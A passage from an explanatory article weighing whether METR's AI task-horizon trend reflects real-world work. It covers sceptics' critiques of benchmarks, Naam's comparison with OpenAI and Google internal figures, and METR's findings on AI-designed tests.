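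Outsiders can't check much of the case, which weakens it. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The interval also starts at 1.3, so it includes accelerations well below Anthropic's threshold.

Sceptics accept that the lines are rising but doubt that they represent work in general. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate usefulness: test makers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI instead of people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and vendors sometimes train for the test. Epoch AI adds that the three measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that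 many people's posts use a chart about software tasks to argue that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on their internal work to compare the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with estimates that extend METR's trend using Epoch's index. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

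The gap's significance for the trend depends on whether it stays constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work improved at METR's pace but started from a lower level, it would be about 18 months behind the benchmark tasks. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the benchmark's growth rate doesn't apply to real work. But four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and the objection to drawing conclusions from a few releases applies to slow growth as much as to fast growth.

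To settle the disagreement, the same people would have to grade every version by the same standard on a long series of real, open-ended tasks. The early results are consistent with both views. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's update. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, but METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing such tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Nobody can say how many doublings that improvement represents, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.
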